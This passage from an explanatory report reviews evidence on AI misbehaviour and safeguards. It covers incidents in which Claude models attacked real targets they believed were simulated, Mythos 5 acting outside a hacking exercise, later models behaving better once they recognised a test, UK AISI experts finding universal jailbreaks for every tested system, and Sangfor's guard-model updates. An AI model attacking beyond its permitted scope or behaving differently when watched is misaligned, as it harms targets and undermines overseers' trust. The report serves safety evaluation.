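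The four cases among 481 million transcripts don't give a meaningful failure rate, because the model had no chance to attack anyone in most of them. The search relied on an AI model to recognise misconduct and did not cover customers' use of Claude. The ten runs in the UK institute's test are easier to interpret because the total number of runs is known. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 21 per cent of its runs, but that rate applies only to a difficult hacking task with the filters off.

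The explanations in these reports are provisional too. In July 2026 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal workings, and by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on Grok or GPT-4o, so they have only the companies' word for those explanations.

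### One exercise, successive models

A developer can turn an incident into a test for later models. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution to check whether its models would break the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent.

There is some evidence that changes in training contributed to this large improvement. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and it had used more of them in its recent models. However, the company designed the exercise used in this comparison around something Mythos 5 had already done, and that model also did unusually badly on related tests, so almost any other model would probably have looked better.

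The later models may also have behaved differently because they recognised a test. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the institute's own replays, newer Claude models attacked less but stated more often that they were being tested. A lower rate of harmful actions in a simulation might therefore mean that a model behaves better in general, or that it behaves better when it suspects someone is watching.

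Anthropic saw no sign in its pre-release checks that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. Those checks had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has now added one, but a test built from a past incident mainly shows whether a developer has fixed that particular problem.

### How long it takes to break the safeguards

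UK AISI has also measured how much work it takes to get past the safeguards of released systems. Its experts act as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of the institute's testing on more than 30 frontier systems, the latest from October 2025. The experts found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

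The work took much longer for some systems than for others. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a successful attack on the earlier model, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. That is about 40 times as much effort:

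7 hours ÷ 10 minutes = 420 ÷ 10 = 42

This is encouraging evidence that developers can strengthen a safeguard. The institute attributes the progress to added layers, including better safety training, live monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. A beginner would need far longer than an expert, so each extra hour an expert needs could prevent many people from completing the attack.

But the comparison covers only two models and one subject, and comparing other models could have produced a much smaller figure. Both attacks eventually succeeded. The institute measured whether the models complied, not whether a beginner could have understood the answers or used them to cause harm.

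Progress was much weaker on subjects other than biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended, partly because companies have built guard models specifically for it. The same model usually took much less time to jailbreak on other subjects, and it answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Subjects with many legitimate uses are also harder to protect, since a strict filter would block a lot of legitimate work. The 40-fold increase may not apply to fraud or harassment.

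The experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones. But keeping the weights private was not enough by itself. The experts broke some closed systems about as quickly as the open ones, including recent releases that failed against simple, widely available jailbreaks.

The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the guard model monitoring it is too weak to follow the conversation. The strength of a system's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work its developer had put into them.

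These figures describe models that are at least a year old, so they can't show whether the time needed has continued to rise. The institute has since reported on particular models and incidents but hasn't published a newer comparison of the same kind.

### A guard model that improved in use

Some of the work of strengthening a safeguard happens after release. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guard model for its customers' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has kept the model up to date since April 2026. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor.

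When the guard model misses a new kind of threat in live traffic, Sangfor's staff confirm the problem and collect at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, check them, train a new version of the model and test it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and needs about two hours of human work. The old process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the team could handle only three or four threats a month. Between April and June, the new process dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that arose. Staff took over the other one, which involved a language with little training data, after two failed attempts.

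Ming and colleagues followed six of these threats through six successive updates. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocked messages that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages that the model blocks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives the score as a percentage, so a perfect guard model would get 100.

| New threat | First version | After the update for this threat | After all six updates |
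|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The first version caught only 43 per cent of harmful messages about gambling. With the second jailbreak technique, it caught 97 per cent of harmful messages but also blocked 67 per cent of harmless ones written in the same style. After the relevant updates, it caught at least about 98 per cent of harmful messages in both cases and wrongly blocked less than 2 per cent of harmless ones. It also did well on other researchers' versions of the three jailbreaks, which suggests that it had learned more than the details of Sangfor's own traffic.

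Screening of older threats didn't get worse. The average score on six public benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues had found that fine-tuning could damage a guard model. Sangfor's method may explain the difference. The company trains each version from the same pretrained model, on the original data for every threat so far, instead of continuing to adjust the previous version. It can therefore discard a bad version without passing on its faults. The approach resembles the replay methods that protected refusals in the forgetting experiments.

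Sangfor's release rule allows a new version to go out automatically if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat since the previous version. Over a longer period, several small losses in a row could pass every check and still add up, as they did when Guo and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model on new subjects. But the largest lasting loss over Sangfor's six updates was only 0.6 points.

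The human check at the start of each update also protects the guard model from its users. An attacker trying to corrupt Sangfor's model would first have to get misleading examples past the company's staff, whereas Tay's users could influence it directly. Ming and colleagues keep this step for that reason, even though it slows the process.

The reported times begin when staff start work on a confirmed threat, so they don't show how many harmful messages got through before anyone noticed. Most of the test messages came from Sangfor's own customers, and its staff helped build the tests. The process works only on single messages and exchanges, so it can't yet update the guard model against failures that develop over a long conversation or an agent's long task.
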